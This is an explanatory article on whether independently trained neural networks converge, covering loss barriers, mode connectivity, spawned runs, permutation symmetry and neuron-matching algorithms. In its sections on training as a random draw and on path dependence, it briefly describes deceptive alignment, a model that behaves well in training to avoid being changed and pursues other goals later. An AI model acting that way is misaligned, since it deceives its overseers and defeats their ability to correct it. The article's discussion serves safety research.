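# Do independent training runs converge? Linear mode connectivity, permutation symmetry and shared features

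## What it would mean for training runs to converge

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights, and training adjusts those weights automatically until the function performs well on a set of examples. Running the same training program twice on the same data with different random seeds (the numbers that start the computer's random number generator) produces two different networks that perform almost equally well. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained a small image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. The runs averaged 94.42% accuracy on the test images, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points.

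The weights, however, look unrelated. *Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) compared the trained weights of image classifiers that had started from different random values and found them essentially orthogonal, about as similar as lists of numbers drawn at random. Whether such runs have converged depends on what one compares. The answer matters to anyone who studies the inside of one trained network and hopes the findings will hold for the next, or who wants to know what a network will do before relying on it.

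### Weights, loss and seeds

Each neuron in a network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant (its bias), and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. ResNet-20, a small image classifier, has about 274,000 weights, so each setting of those weights is a point in a space of about 274,000 dimensions, called weight space.

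The loss is a number that measures how badly a network's outputs fit the data. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) lowers it in small steps. At each step, SGD takes a random batch of examples, calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss on that batch, and adjusts all the weights slightly in those directions. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained ResNet-20 for about 63,000 such steps with 128 images per batch.

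The seed fixes the starting weights, the order of the examples, any random flips and crops of the images, and any random switching-off of neurons during training. It does not control all the randomness, because fast graphics-card libraries do not always add numbers in the same order. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, varied several of these sources of randomness one at a time, with 100 runs for each, and found that it hardly mattered which one they varied. They also trained two networks that were identical except for one weight, which differed by the smallest amount the computer could represent. The networks' accuracies were 41.27% and 30.85% after three passes through the data, and 90.12% and 90.0% at the end of training. Over many repetitions, this one-bit change produced nearly as much variation between finished networks as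 all the other sources together.

Training greatly amplifies tiny differences, but the final scores still agree. Independent runs train the same architecture on the same data, with different random initializations and data orders. Spawned runs share their first steps. Frankle and colleagues train one network for a while, copy it, and finish training the two copies with different data orders and image alterations. The distinction matters because a shared starting point may be enough to make two spawned runs end close together.

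### The straight line between two networks

Distance in weight space is hard to interpret, so researchers often look at what lies between two networks. They mix the two sets of weights in varying proportions, run each mixture on the data, and record the loss. If A and B are the two lists of weights and L is the loss, the loss barrier, in the form that Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, take over from Frankle and colleagues, is

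barrier(A, B) = [the maximum, for λ from 0 to 1, of L((1 − λ)A + λB)] − ½[L(A) + L(B)].

Some authors subtract the interpolated loss (1 − λ)L(A) + λL(B) at each point instead of the average, which makes no difference when the two ends are equally good. Two networks are mode connected if some path between them, straight or curved, keeps the loss low. They are linearly mode connected if the barrier along the straight path is about zero. In practice this requires a threshold. Frankle and colleagues, who measure classification error rather than loss, accept a rise of less than 2 percentage points. A basin is a region of weight space in which trained networks are linearly mode connected.

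A small example shows how a barrier can arise between two networks that compute the same function. Network A computes relu(x) + relu(−x), which equals |x|. It has two hidden neurons, with input weights 1 and −1, and both output weights are 1. Network B is A with its two neurons swapped, so its input weights are −1 and 1. Both compute |x| exactly. Averaging their weights makes both input weights zero, so the averaged network outputs 0 for every x. On the inputs −1 and 1, where the right answer is 1, its squared error is 1. A mixture with proportion λ of B outputs |1 − 2λ|·|x|, so the error on these inputs rises from 0 to 1 at the midpoint and then falls back to 0. Swapping B's neurons back removes the barrier, because the two networks then have identical weights.

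The same example explains part of the puzzle about orthogonal weights. As lists, A is (1, −1, 1, 1) and B is (−1, 1, 1, 1). The products of their matching entries add up to zero, so the lists are orthogonal even though they describe the same function.

The general reason for this is permutation symmetry. Reordering the neurons of a hidden layer doesn't change the network's function, provided each neuron keeps its incoming and outgoing weights. A layer of 512 neurons has 512! orderings, so a network with three such layers has (512!)³ versions that behave identically. Ainsworth and colleagues put the number at about 10^3498, compared with an upper estimate of 10^82 atoms in the observable universe. Which version a run ends in depends on the random seed. Neuron matching tries to remove this difference by reordering one network's neurons to make it as similar as possible to another network. Ainsworth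 and colleagues argue that, after matching, most networks trained by SGD may lie in nearly a single basin.

Reordering cannot fully explain the differences between independent runs, though, because two networks that differ only in the order of their neurons give the same answer to every input, while independently trained networks disagree on some inputs.

### Five things that may converge

The strictest standard is that the weights agree up to symmetry, meaning that one network's hidden units can be reordered so that its weights match the other's. If the match were exact, the two networks would compute the same function, so they would also be equal on every other comparison. The actual evidence is weaker. It is usually a low loss barrier after matching, and the loss is an average over a particular dataset. Two networks can therefore have no barrier between them and still give different outputs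 on individual inputs, especially inputs unlike any in that dataset.

Outputs on familiar inputs, meaning new examples of the same kind as the training data, are easier to compare, but accuracy scores and individual answers have to be compared separately. In Summers and Dinneen's experiment, the networks were about 90% accurate, and pairs of them disagreed on 10.7% of the test images. Disagreement would have been zero if both networks in a pair had made exactly the same mistakes, and about 20% if they had made none in common, so they shared many of their errors but not all.

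Jordan's 60,000 runs produced networks that were almost exactly equal in quality but still differed on individual images. For example, 36.2% of the networks classified one test image correctly, and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the two results were independent, 21.97% of the networks should have got both right, and 21.83% did. Nearly all pairs of test images behaved like this, so a seed that scores unusually well mostly does so only on that particular test set. When Jordan split the test images into two halves, the best quarter of runs on one half beat the average on the other by only 0.02%. He estimates that, on an unlimited supply of similar images, the runs' accuracy would have a standard deviation of about 0.033 percentage points.

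Language models show a similar split between the average and the particulars, but the particulars vary more. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports eight-seed experiments on models with 1.3 billion weights. Their perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, stayed relatively stable, but their benchmark accuracy varied greatly, even when the data order was fixed and only the initialization changed. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares the probabilities that different runs assign to the next token (roughly, the next word). These probabilities converged sharply, then diverged sharply, then slowly converged again. The final convergence was faster in larger models and never happened in smaller ones. Predictions converged more reliably for frequent words and function words than for rare words and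 content words. A literature review in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) also cites work finding that finished language models retain identifiable traces of their seed. Training on the same data therefore doesn't guarantee the same model, at least at modest sizes.

Inside the network, one can compare representations (the patterns of activation that a layer produces for each input) and mechanisms (the computations that turn those patterns into an answer). Two networks can have the same representations but different mechanisms. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022) borrows an example from the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra in which the task is to tell blue objects of one shape from red objects of another. Two networks trained on this task could both record colour and shape in their hidden layers, while the output layer of one uses colour and that of the other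 uses shape. Their hidden layers would agree fully, as would their answers on the training data, but they would give opposite answers if the colours were swapped and the shapes kept the same.

Off-distribution behaviour is behaviour on inputs like these, of a kind that the training data did not contain. Networks that agree on familiar data can still differ a lot off-distribution. In the |x| example, a network that always outputs 1 also has zero error on the inputs −1 and 1, but it is wrong by 2 at x = 3. Jordan found a milder version of this in 1,000 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Their estimated true spread in accuracy was 0.034 percentage points on ordinary test photographs and 0.257 on a test set of sketches.

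The five kinds of agreement do not form a strict hierarchy, either. Two runs could behave identically but differ in mechanism. For example, 2·relu(x) − x also gives |x| for every x, but by a different computation from network A's.

### Training as a random draw

Cold Takes' *Supplement to “Why AI alignment could be hard”* describes training as a search through a space of candidate models for one that performs well. The random-program picture, the view furthest from convergence, adds that the search in effect returns a random one of all the programs that perform well on the training data. How often runs agree then depends on how likely each program is to be chosen. *Deep learning as program synthesis* hypothesises that deep learning searches for simple, compositional algorithms that explain the data. If simpler programs were sufficiently more likely to be chosen, training would return almost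 the same program every time. Agreement between runs is therefore evidence only against a version of the picture in which the probability is spread widely over programs that behave differently.

The concern behind this is inner alignment, the problem of whether a trained network ends up with the goals its developers intended. Hubinger's talk is about the hardest case, a model that performs well in training to avoid being changed, but would pursue other goals later. In training it behaves exactly like a model with the intended goals, so both fit the training data equally well. Which one training produces then depends on inductive bias, the tendency of a training method to favour some solutions over others that fit equally well. If that bias amounts to a wide random draw, the network's goals are a matter of luck. Some writers count the possible goals to argue that most of the outcomes would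 be bad, but their critics dispute this.

### High and low path dependence

*Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (Hebbar and Hubinger, 2022) defines path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of the training process. When path dependence is high, the circuits (groups of connected features that carry out an identifiable computation) that form early differ from run to run, survive to the end of training, and shape what forms after them. Predicting the result then requires working through the order in which the network learns things. When path dependence is low, that order hardly matters. Training often destroys early circuits and replaces them with better ones, and similar runs arrive at essentially the same solution.

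If path dependence is high, a laboratory that copied another's safe recipe with small changes might get a model with different goals, so Hebbar and Hubinger suggest that laboratories might have to follow each other's procedures very precisely. The risk is smaller if a careless copy would also spoil the model's abilities, because the laboratory would then notice. Low path dependence removes most of the worry about differences between laboratories, but the shared outcome could still be bad, and a bad outcome would be harder to avoid.

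Early checks, by contrast, are more useful when path dependence is high. Suppose that researchers can identify the goals of a half-trained model but not of the finished one, which is too complicated. Under high path dependence, the half-trained model's properties tend to last, but under low path dependence, a late reorganization may change the goals the researchers identified.

Putting all this on one scale assumes that consistency over time trades off against consistency between runs, and Hebbar and Hubinger say they do not know whether it does. Hubinger allows in his talk that a training process could have both. He leaned slightly towards low path dependence at the time, and later agreed with a commenter, Robert Kirk, that the answer probably varies between training processes.

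Another commenter offered to bet that most current architectures have almost no path dependence, because results replicate so well. The reply described a small experiment. A two-layer network with 500 hidden neurons, trained on toy data, settles on one boundary between the classes. If it trains with a penalty on large weights for roughly the first 100 steps, and then without, it settles on a different boundary, which was still there 5,000 steps later. According to the reply, practically every random start could lead to the same result even though an easy change early in training leads to a different one. The commenter accepted this but declined to call it path dependence. They disagreed largely over the word, but the experiment limits what replication across seeds can establish, since changing the seed tests only the kinds of variation that seeds produce.

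### Repeatability and foresight

Runs are repeatable in some respect if the next one will resemble the last. Foresight means knowing the result before any run. Hubinger says that a model trained on the coloured shapes always goes by colour. Someone who has seen ten such runs can confidently predict the eleventh, but may not know why the model uses colour or what it would use in a task with sounds instead of pictures. Foresight requires a theory of inductive bias, and in 2022 Hubinger thought researchers understood inductive biases poorly.

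We can also predict the statistics of many runs without being able to predict the outcome of any one run. For two-class problems, Jordan derives a formula for the variance in test accuracy between runs, which is roughly the average error rate divided by twice the number of test examples. With 5% errors on 10,000 images, the standard deviation should be about 0.16 percentage points. He checked the formula on 511 ways of dividing the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups, and it fitted very closely. The formula needs an estimate of the error rate, which one run can supply, but it doesn't predict which images the next network will get wrong.

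Repeatability is very useful when developers can inspect the first model properly, because they can then treat it as a trial for the second. It is much less useful for properties that no available test detects. If every run of a procedure produced a model that behaved well only during training, comparing the runs would not reveal the problem, because every model would have it.

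## Interpolating between trained networks as they are

The straight line between two independently trained networks usually passes through useless networks. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, trained VGG-16, a standard image classifier, twice on CIFAR-10. Both networks got about 7% of the test images wrong. The network halfway between them got 90% wrong, the same as guessing among ten classes. Results like this had suggested that every run ends in a separate valley of the loss surface.

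Garipov and colleagues found that pairs of trained networks can be connected by curved paths along which the loss hardly rises. Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018) independently found such paths at the same time, in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*. Neither group reordered the networks' neurons after training.

### Curved paths

The method of Garipov and colleagues keeps the two trained networks, w₁ and w₂, fixed and places one movable point θ between them. The simplest path runs straight from w₁ to θ and then straight from θ to w₂. At each step, the algorithm picks a random position on this path, builds the network with the weights found there, measures its loss on a batch of training data, and shifts θ so as to lower that loss. Many such steps bring down the average loss along the whole path. A smooth version uses a quadratic Bézier curve,

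φ(t) = (1 − t)²w₁ + 2t(1 − t)θ + t²w₂, for t from 0 to 1.

The table gives their test errors in percent, for the worse of the two ends and for the worst point on each path.

| Network and dataset | Ends | Straight line | Bézier curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.5 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 7.0 | 90.0 | 7.0 |
| ResNet-158, CIFAR-10 | 5.7 | 80.0 | 6.2 |
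| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 29.9 | 99.0 | 31.2 |
| ResNet-164, CIFAR-100 | 24.4 | 98.8 | 26.1 |

The training loss of VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 follows the same pattern. It is 0.04 at the endpoints and at most 0.04 on the curve, but it reaches 2.57 on the straight line, which is higher than the loss of an untrained network (about 2.3). The curve is only 1.55 times as long as the line. The pattern also held for a recurrent network trained to predict the next word, whose test perplexity was 79 at the endpoints, at most 84 on the curve, and 616 at the worst point on the line.

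Draxler and colleagues borrowed their method from chemistry, where it finds the easiest route for a molecule from one stable state to another. The method places a chain of networks between two trained ones and moves each network in the chain downhill, but only at right angles to the chain, so that none of them slides along it towards an end. Where the loss still rises between two neighbours, another network is inserted. They used ten runs per architecture. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the training loss averaged 0.016 at the ends and 0.032 at the highest point of the path, and the test error rose from 8.5% to 8.9%. Test error rose more on CIFAR-100, by up to 2.2 percentage points for one of the deep architectures. The rise in loss along the path was smaller in deeper networks and in wider ones.

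Their explanation is spare capacity. A two-neuron network that computes |x| has no spare neurons, and it shows how the explanation could work. Network A has input weights 1 and −1, and network B has them swapped. Every path from A to B, even a curved one, introduces error, because the first neuron's input weight must pass through zero on its way from 1 to −1. At that point the second neuron can respond to positive inputs or to negative ones, but not both.

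Adding a third neuron with input weight 1 and output weight 0 lets the first two neurons swap places while the network computes |x| throughout. First, the first neuron's output weight shifts gradually onto the third, which leaves the function unchanged because the two neurons respond identically. The first neuron now has no influence, so its input weight can move from 1 to −1. The second neuron's output weight then shifts onto the first in the same way. Finally, the second neuron's input weight moves from −1 to 1 and the third neuron's output weight shifts onto it, leaving the third idle again. Draxler and colleagues describe the same procedure for a small logic problem.

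A curved path can lead from a network to a reordered copy of itself or to a network that behaves differently, and for real networks it does the latter. Fort and colleagues followed such a path and found that accuracy stayed nearly constant while individual predictions changed. Garipov and colleagues tested for such differences by averaging the outputs of one end network with those of a second network further along the path, which helps only if the two make different mistakes. Once the second network was about 40% of the way along, this worked as well as averaging the two independently trained end networks.

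Connection by a curve is therefore a weak kind of convergence, and connection by a straight line is a stricter test. Low-loss curves are also plentiful. Two searches between the same pair of VGG-16 networks found curves whose bends were 29.6 units apart, when the networks themselves were 50 apart. Benton, Maddox and colleagues (2021), in *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*, then found multi-dimensional regions of low loss that join many independent runs. If nearly every solution that training finds is connected to every other, being connected doesn't distinguish one solution from another.

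### When the basin becomes fixed

Independent runs fail that test, so Frankle and colleagues asked how much training two runs must share to pass it. They trained a network for k steps, copied it, and finished training the two copies separately. They then measured the error of 30 evenly spaced mixtures of the two networks' weights. They repeated this for many values of k, each time with three initializations and three data orders.

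With k = 0, the copies share only their initial weights. For every network except the smallest, the error on the line between the copies rose to the level of guessing, so the initial weights alone do not determine where a larger network ends up. The smallest network, LeNet, was trained on handwritten digits, and its error rose by less than one percentage point.

A little shared training changes this. ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 became stable at about step 2,000, or 3% of the way through training, and VGG-16 at about step 1,000, or 1.5%. On ImageNet, ResNet-50 became stable 20% of the way through training and Inception-v3 at 16%. After these points, changing the data order no longer affected which basin the network finished in. The ImageNet figures are based on test error. On the training images, ResNet-50 became stable later, and Inception-v3 did not become stable at any k that Frankle and colleagues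 tried.

Copies made later also have less time to drift apart, which could have produced the whole effect. Frankle and colleagues checked this on CIFAR-10 by training every pair of copies for the full number of steps from step k and restarting the step-size schedule. The results were indistinguishable from the earlier ones, so the effect depends on the state the network has reached by step k.

Some evidence suggests that runs in one basin share more than a low loss. Frankle and colleagues also deleted most of a trained network's weights, reset the remaining weights to their values at step k, and trained this sparse network again. The sparsest of these networks regained full accuracy only if they, too, had become stable to changes of data order by step k. *Model Merging* (2026), a text on combining trained networks, concludes from this work that linearly connected solutions from the same initialization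 share a trainable sparse subnetwork.

### How small a difference is enough

In the spawning experiments, the copies receive different data from step k to the end. A barrier might come from that continuing noise or from one small difference at the start. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) separate these two possible causes in *The Butterfly Effect*. They copy a network, nudge the weights of one copy once, and then train both on the same batches in the same order, with the same image alterations and deterministic arithmetic. Without the nudge, the copies finish identical.

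For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, a change at initialization of 0.01% of the size of the initial weights produced a large barrier by the end of training, even when only a single weight was changed. Summers and Dinneen's one-bit experiment had shown that such runs come to disagree in their predictions, and this result shows that they also end in different basins.

The sensitivity fades quickly. The same nudges caused much smaller barriers when Kwok and colleagues applied them 0.5% of the way through training (after about 125 of 25,000 steps). Past the halfway point, only nudges of about 10% of the initial scale produced any barrier. The direction of the nudge hardly mattered at initialization, but later on, networks withstood random noise better than an extra training step on fresh data. When a network becomes stable therefore depends on the kind of nudge.

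Kwok and colleagues found no exponential growth in the distance between the two copies or in the barrier, although the name suggests mathematical chaos, in which small differences grow exponentially. In the vision experiments, the final distance predicted the height of the barrier well.

Larger batches, a slower initial increase in step size, and a wider, shallower network all made runs more stable, while Adam, a popular alternative to plain SGD, and a penalty on large weights made them less stable. Even with the wider network and the slower increase combined, a nudge at initialization led to a barrier, although theory suggests that extremely wide networks can connect without any reordering of their neurons.

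### Starting from a pre-trained network

Most language models in use have been fine-tuned, meaning that a network already trained on a large body of data was trained further on a narrower task. Copies of a pre-trained network share much of their training, so the results above suggest that they should finish in the same basin. This mostly held for image classifiers. Kwok and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10, and also did the reverse. Fine-tuning runs were generally more stable than runs from a random start, and longer pre-training made them more stable still.

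Language models did not follow the pattern. The same group fine-tuned versions of BERT, an early language model, after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pre-training. On two tasks that involve judging whether one text answers or implies another, the model with the most pre-training had the highest barriers. OLMo, a newer model with about a billion weights, showed a similar tendency when fine-tuned on school mathematics problems. On the study's conference poster, Altıntaş, Kwok and colleagues also report that extra pre-training on ImageNet made an image transformer ten times less stable when fine-tuned on CIFAR-100.

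Kwok and colleagues suspect that heavy pre-training overfits the original data and leaves the network brittle, but they did not test this, and their fine-tuning results average only two runs each. Those results are still enough to show that more shared training does not always make the outcome more stable. A developer who fine-tunes one language model twice may get networks in two different basins, which can generalize differently.

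### Changing the optimizer

All these experiments vary only chance events and keep the training recipe fixed. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, vary the optimizer, the rule that turns the calculated directions into weight changes. AdamW, the usual choice for large language models, rescales the change to each weight separately. Muon, a newer rule, treats each layer's table of weights as a whole and evens out the strength of the change across directions. If training settles, AdamW limits the size of every individual weight in the solution, while Muon limits how strongly a layer can stretch any input.

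Zhang and colleagues prove that if a network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and that layer is wide enough, the perfect solutions that respect one optimizer's limit are all connected by curves. The proof for Muon merges neurons that switch on for the same training examples until few remain active, then uses the inactive neurons to pass from one solution to another, much as the |x| example used its third neuron. The required width is four times the number of on-off patterns that a neuron could show across the training set. That number can grow extremely fast with the data, so the theorem guarantees little about networks of ordinary width. In a narrow network that Zhang and colleagues constructed, AdamW and Muon reach perfect solutions that no path can join without a rise in loss, although solutions from the same optimizer do connect.

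They also trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, with two optimizers, AdamW and Muon. The resulting weights were visibly different. With AdamW, a few directions in a layer stretched the input far more than the rest, while with Muon the stretching was more even. The straight line between the models had a substantial loss barrier. Curved low-loss paths between models trained with the same optimizer kept that optimizer's pattern throughout, while a path from an AdamW model to a Muon model changed gradually from one pattern to the other. Repeated runs with one optimizer would never have revealed the second kind of solution, so agreement across seeds doesn't show that a different training recipe would lead to the same kind.

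### How differently the basins predict

The barrier matters to developers who merge networks by averaging their weights, because this works only when the barrier is low. But the barrier does not measure how differently the two networks behave. Ensembles can help measure this, because an ensemble averages the outputs of several networks and outperforms them only to the extent that they make different mistakes.

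*How Good is a Single Basin?* (Lion, Noci and colleagues, 2024) used ResNet-20 to compare ensembles of independent runs with ensembles of spawned runs that share enough early training to finish in one basin. The table shows test accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Single network | Ensemble of spawned runs | Ensemble of independent runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.0 | 94.2 | 94.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.4 | 75.9 | 78.2 |
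| Tiny ImageNet | 55.4 | 59.8 | 62.9 |

Mixing the weights of the independent runs in random proportions lowered accuracy by 54 to 72 percentage points, while mixing those of the spawned runs barely lowered it. The gains from ensembling differed much less. The spawned runs achieved about four fifths of the independent runs' gain on CIFAR-10 and just over half on CIFAR-100. Networks in the same basin therefore disagree a good deal, though less than networks in separate basins.

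Direct measurements of disagreement support this. Garipov and colleagues found that two independent ResNet-164 networks gave different answers on 20.0% of the CIFAR-100 test images, compared with 14.6% for two networks saved late in a single run. The gap widens on unfamiliar images. Fort and colleagues showed photographs of house numbers to networks trained on CIFAR-10. Independent runs scored 0.384 on a measure that is zero when all predictions are identical, while networks from a single run scored 0.153. They also found that the initial weights contributed more to the differences between runs than the order of the data.

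However, a basin does not strictly limit what its networks can compute. Lion and colleagues took a partly trained network whose basin was already fixed and trained it to imitate the outputs of a fully trained network from another basin. Ensembles of these imitators stayed within one basin and came much closer to the accuracy of ensembles of independent runs. The first basin evidently contains networks that behave much like those in the second, but ordinary training from that starting point does not reach them.

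### Different basins or different orderings

Spawned runs show that, for networks trained from scratch, chance events early in training determine which basin a network ends up in. This doesn't establish that different basins hold different solutions, because the straight-line test would put the two-neuron networks A and B in separate basins even though they compute the same function.

The ensemble results show that independent runs can't all be exact reordered copies of one network, because averaging identical outputs would gain nothing. The runs could still be different networks in what is essentially one basin, with their neurons in different orders, since spawned runs in a single basin also differ from each other.

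Kwok and colleagues tested whether differences in neuron order explained the barrier between their nudged copies by matching the neurons before measuring it. Matching did not lower the barrier at all, although it does lower barriers between networks that started from different random weights. They conclude that the nudge probably made the copies differ in function, not just in the order of their neurons. Consistent with this, networks with higher barriers also had less similar representations in their last hidden layer. But the matching algorithm finds only an approximately best reordering, so a better one might still remove the barrier.

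## How the neurons of two networks are matched

A network's neurons can be reordered in far too many ways to check each one, so neuron matching needs a score that a computer can maximize without trying every ordering. Ainsworth and colleagues give three algorithms, which use the neurons' responses to data, their weights, or the loss of the averaged network. All three rely on the same calculation, which is easy to do by hand for three neurons.

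### One assignment by hand

Suppose networks A and B each take two inputs and have three neurons in their first hidden layer. The incoming weights of A's neurons are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Those of B's neurons are (0.1, 0.9), (0.9, 1.1) and (1.0, 0.1). Both networks receive the same inputs in the same order, so we can compare these weights directly. The score for a pair of neurons is the inner product of their weights, which we get by multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. For A's first neuron (A1) and B's second (B2), the score is 1 × 0.9 + 0 × 1.1 = 0.9.

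| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| A2 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| A3 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

We match each neuron of A with a different neuron of B so that the total score is as high as possible. We can't match every neuron with its highest-scoring partner, because A2 and A3 both score highest with B2. If we match A2 with B2, the best possible total is 3.1. If we match A3 with B2, we can match A2 with B1 and A1 with B3, for a total of 1.0 + 0.9 + 2.0 = 3.9, the highest of the six possible pairings.

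The highest total also gives the smallest distance between the two sets of weights. The squared distance equals the sum of the squares of all the weights, which reordering doesn't change, minus twice the total. Here the squared distance falls from 3.25 in the original order to 7.85 − 2 × 3.9 = 0.05.

B's neurons now go in the order B3, B1, B2, and their biases and outgoing weights have to move with them. Suppose the outgoing weights of B1, B2 and B3 are 2, −1 and 0.5. After the reordering, they become 0.5, 2 and −1. With ReLU neurons and no biases, the input (1, 1) produces the activations 1.0, 2.0 and 1.1 before the reordering and 1.1, 1.0 and 2.0 after it. The output is 0.55 both times.

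Finding the best pairing in such a table is called the linear assignment problem. The number of possible pairings grows very quickly with the number of neurons, but the standard Hungarian algorithm finds the best one in polynomial time, which grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of neurons.

### Matching by activations

Activation matching pairs neurons that respond alike. It runs both networks on the same training examples and records every neuron's activations. The score for a pair, one neuron from each network, is the product of their activations, summed over the examples. Solving an assignment problem for each hidden layer gives the one-to-one matching with the highest total score. This matching also minimizes the total squared difference between A's activations and B's reordered ones.

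Each layer can be matched separately, because reordering a network's neurons does not change their activations. Each assignment therefore has an exact solution. The last step is to reorder B's weights so that the rows of each layer's table follow the new order of that layer's neurons and the columns follow that of the previous layer's. The method needs only one pass through the training data, and Ainsworth and colleagues suggest that part of the data may be enough. Using correlations instead of products worked equally well.

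Tatro and colleagues had independently proposed nearly the same algorithm in 2020. They used it to find better curved paths between networks, while Ainsworth and colleagues used it to test straight ones.

### Matching by weights

Weight matching needs no data. It searches for the reordering of B's neurons that minimizes the distance between the two networks' weights, as in the hand calculation. That calculation was easy because the inputs have a fixed order. Deeper in the network, a neuron's incoming weights follow the order of the previous layer and its outgoing weights follow the order of the next layer, so the best order for one layer depends on the orders chosen for its neighbours.

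With one hidden layer, solving a single assignment problem still gives the exact answer. With two or more, Ainsworth and colleagues prove that matching is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Their proof starts from the quadratic assignment problem, an NP-hard problem that involves two tables and applies the same reordering to the rows and columns of one of them. They convert it into a matching problem by adding a large number to the diagonal of one table and subtracting it from the diagonal of the other, which forces both layers to take the same order. Any fast method for matching networks would therefore also solve the quadratic assignment problem.

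They therefore settle for an approximate method that improves one layer at a time. Let Aₖ and Bₖ be the tables of weights leading into layer k, with one row for each neuron in that layer. Let Pₖ be the table of zeros and ones that puts B's layer k into its current order. The algorithm starts with B's original order and visits the hidden layers in random sequence. At layer k it computes the table of scores

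S = Aₖ Pₖ₋₁ Bₖᵀ + Aₖ₊₁ᵀ Pₖ₊₁ Bₖ₊₁,

where ᵀ means swapping rows and columns. The first term compares incoming weights and the second compares outgoing weights, with the neighbouring layers in their current orders. The algorithm solves the assignment problem for S, puts layer k into the resulting order, and moves on. It repeats these passes until nothing changes.

Every change raises the total score, so the algorithm can never return to an earlier combination of orders. Because there are only finitely many combinations, it must eventually stop. But it may stop when no change to a single layer would raise the score, even if changing two layers together would.

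A small example from Ainsworth and colleagues shows why the outgoing weights and the repeated passes matter. Networks A and B each have two hidden layers of two neurons. In both networks, the first-layer neurons multiply the input by 1 and 1.1 (taking the example's small constant to be 0.1). A's output depends only on the first neuron in each layer, and B's only on the second, so for a positive input x, A outputs x and B outputs 1.1x. If the neurons are matched from the input forwards using only their incoming weights, they stay where they are, because the first-layer weights are already identical. The averaged network then outputs about 0.55x.

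If weight matching visits the first layer first, it also leaves that layer unchanged. It then swaps the neurons in the second layer, because this matches their outgoing weights better. After that change, swapping the neurons in the first layer also matches their outgoing weights better, so the next pass swaps them. The averaged network then outputs 1.05x.

Singh and Jaggi's *Model Fusion via Optimal Transport* (2020), the best-known forerunner, goes through the layers only once. It also allows soft matches, in which one neuron corresponds partly to several others. Ainsworth and colleagues compared its weight-based version with weight matching on two ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet. The averaged network had an accuracy of 1.38% with the earlier method and 51.01% with weight matching. Weight matching limited to a single pass reached only 7%, so the repeated passes probably explain much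 of the difference. On a smaller VGG-11 network trained on CIFAR-10, the two methods were close, at 86.0% and 86.6%.

### Searching by the loss

The straight-through method looks for the order that gives the network halfway between A and B the lowest loss. Ordinary gradient descent can't do this, because an order cannot change by a small amount. The method gets around the problem with an auxiliary set of weights, C, that can change freely. C starts as a copy of A, and each step then works as follows:

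1. Use weight matching to find the reordering of B that is closest to C.
2. Average this reordered B with A, and measure the loss of the average on a batch of training data.
3. Calculate how changes to the reordered B's weights would lower that loss, and make those changes to C instead.

The method reorders B's weights but never changes their values. As C moves, a different reordering of B may become the closest to C, and the next step tries it. The first step gives the ordinary weight-matching solution because C still equals A. Starting C at A also led to better final results than starting it at random, though Ainsworth and colleagues could not explain why the advantage lasted.

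### Cost and accuracy

Weight matching on one graphics card took 3 seconds for a network with three hidden layers of 512 neurons, 33 seconds for a ResNet-50, and 194 seconds for a ResNet-20 widened 32 times. The straight-through method needs far more computation because it repeats weight matching within a training loop. Ainsworth and colleagues got their lowest barriers with it, but the other two methods came fairly close.

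Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, found that weight matching works as well as activation matching on wide, fully trained networks, but that activation matching is generally more reliable on narrower or less trained ones. Weight matching relies on large weights, which appear later in training. Deleting the smallest weights before matching made no difference, but deleting weights at random made the matches worse.

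Matching does not make the two networks' weights nearly equal. Ito, Yamada and Kumagai (2024), in *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching*, found that weight matching reduced the distance between two ResNet-20 networks by only 7%, and between two simple digit classifiers by 20%. They explain its success by how each layer stretches its inputs, which it does more in some directions than in others. The amounts of stretching, which reordering can't change, were already nearly the same across ten runs. Weight matching changes the directions, mainly lining up those with the strongest stretching. The signals that reach the hidden layers lie mostly along these directions, so the averaged layer can respond much as the originals do. In the larger networks the directions matched only partially, scoring at most about 0.2 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Activation matching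 seemed to work in the same way.

Ito and colleagues also tried a later version of the straight-through approach on the same pairs of networks. It gave low barriers too, but the distance between the ResNet-20 networks didn't shrink and the strongest directions didn't line up. Very different neuron orders can therefore connect the same two networks with a low barrier. This makes a low barrier weaker evidence that the paired neurons do the same job, particularly when the search chose the order for its low loss. When networks B and C were each matched to a third network, A, the barrier between B and C was lower with the weight-matching orders than with the straight-through ones.

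### Newer methods

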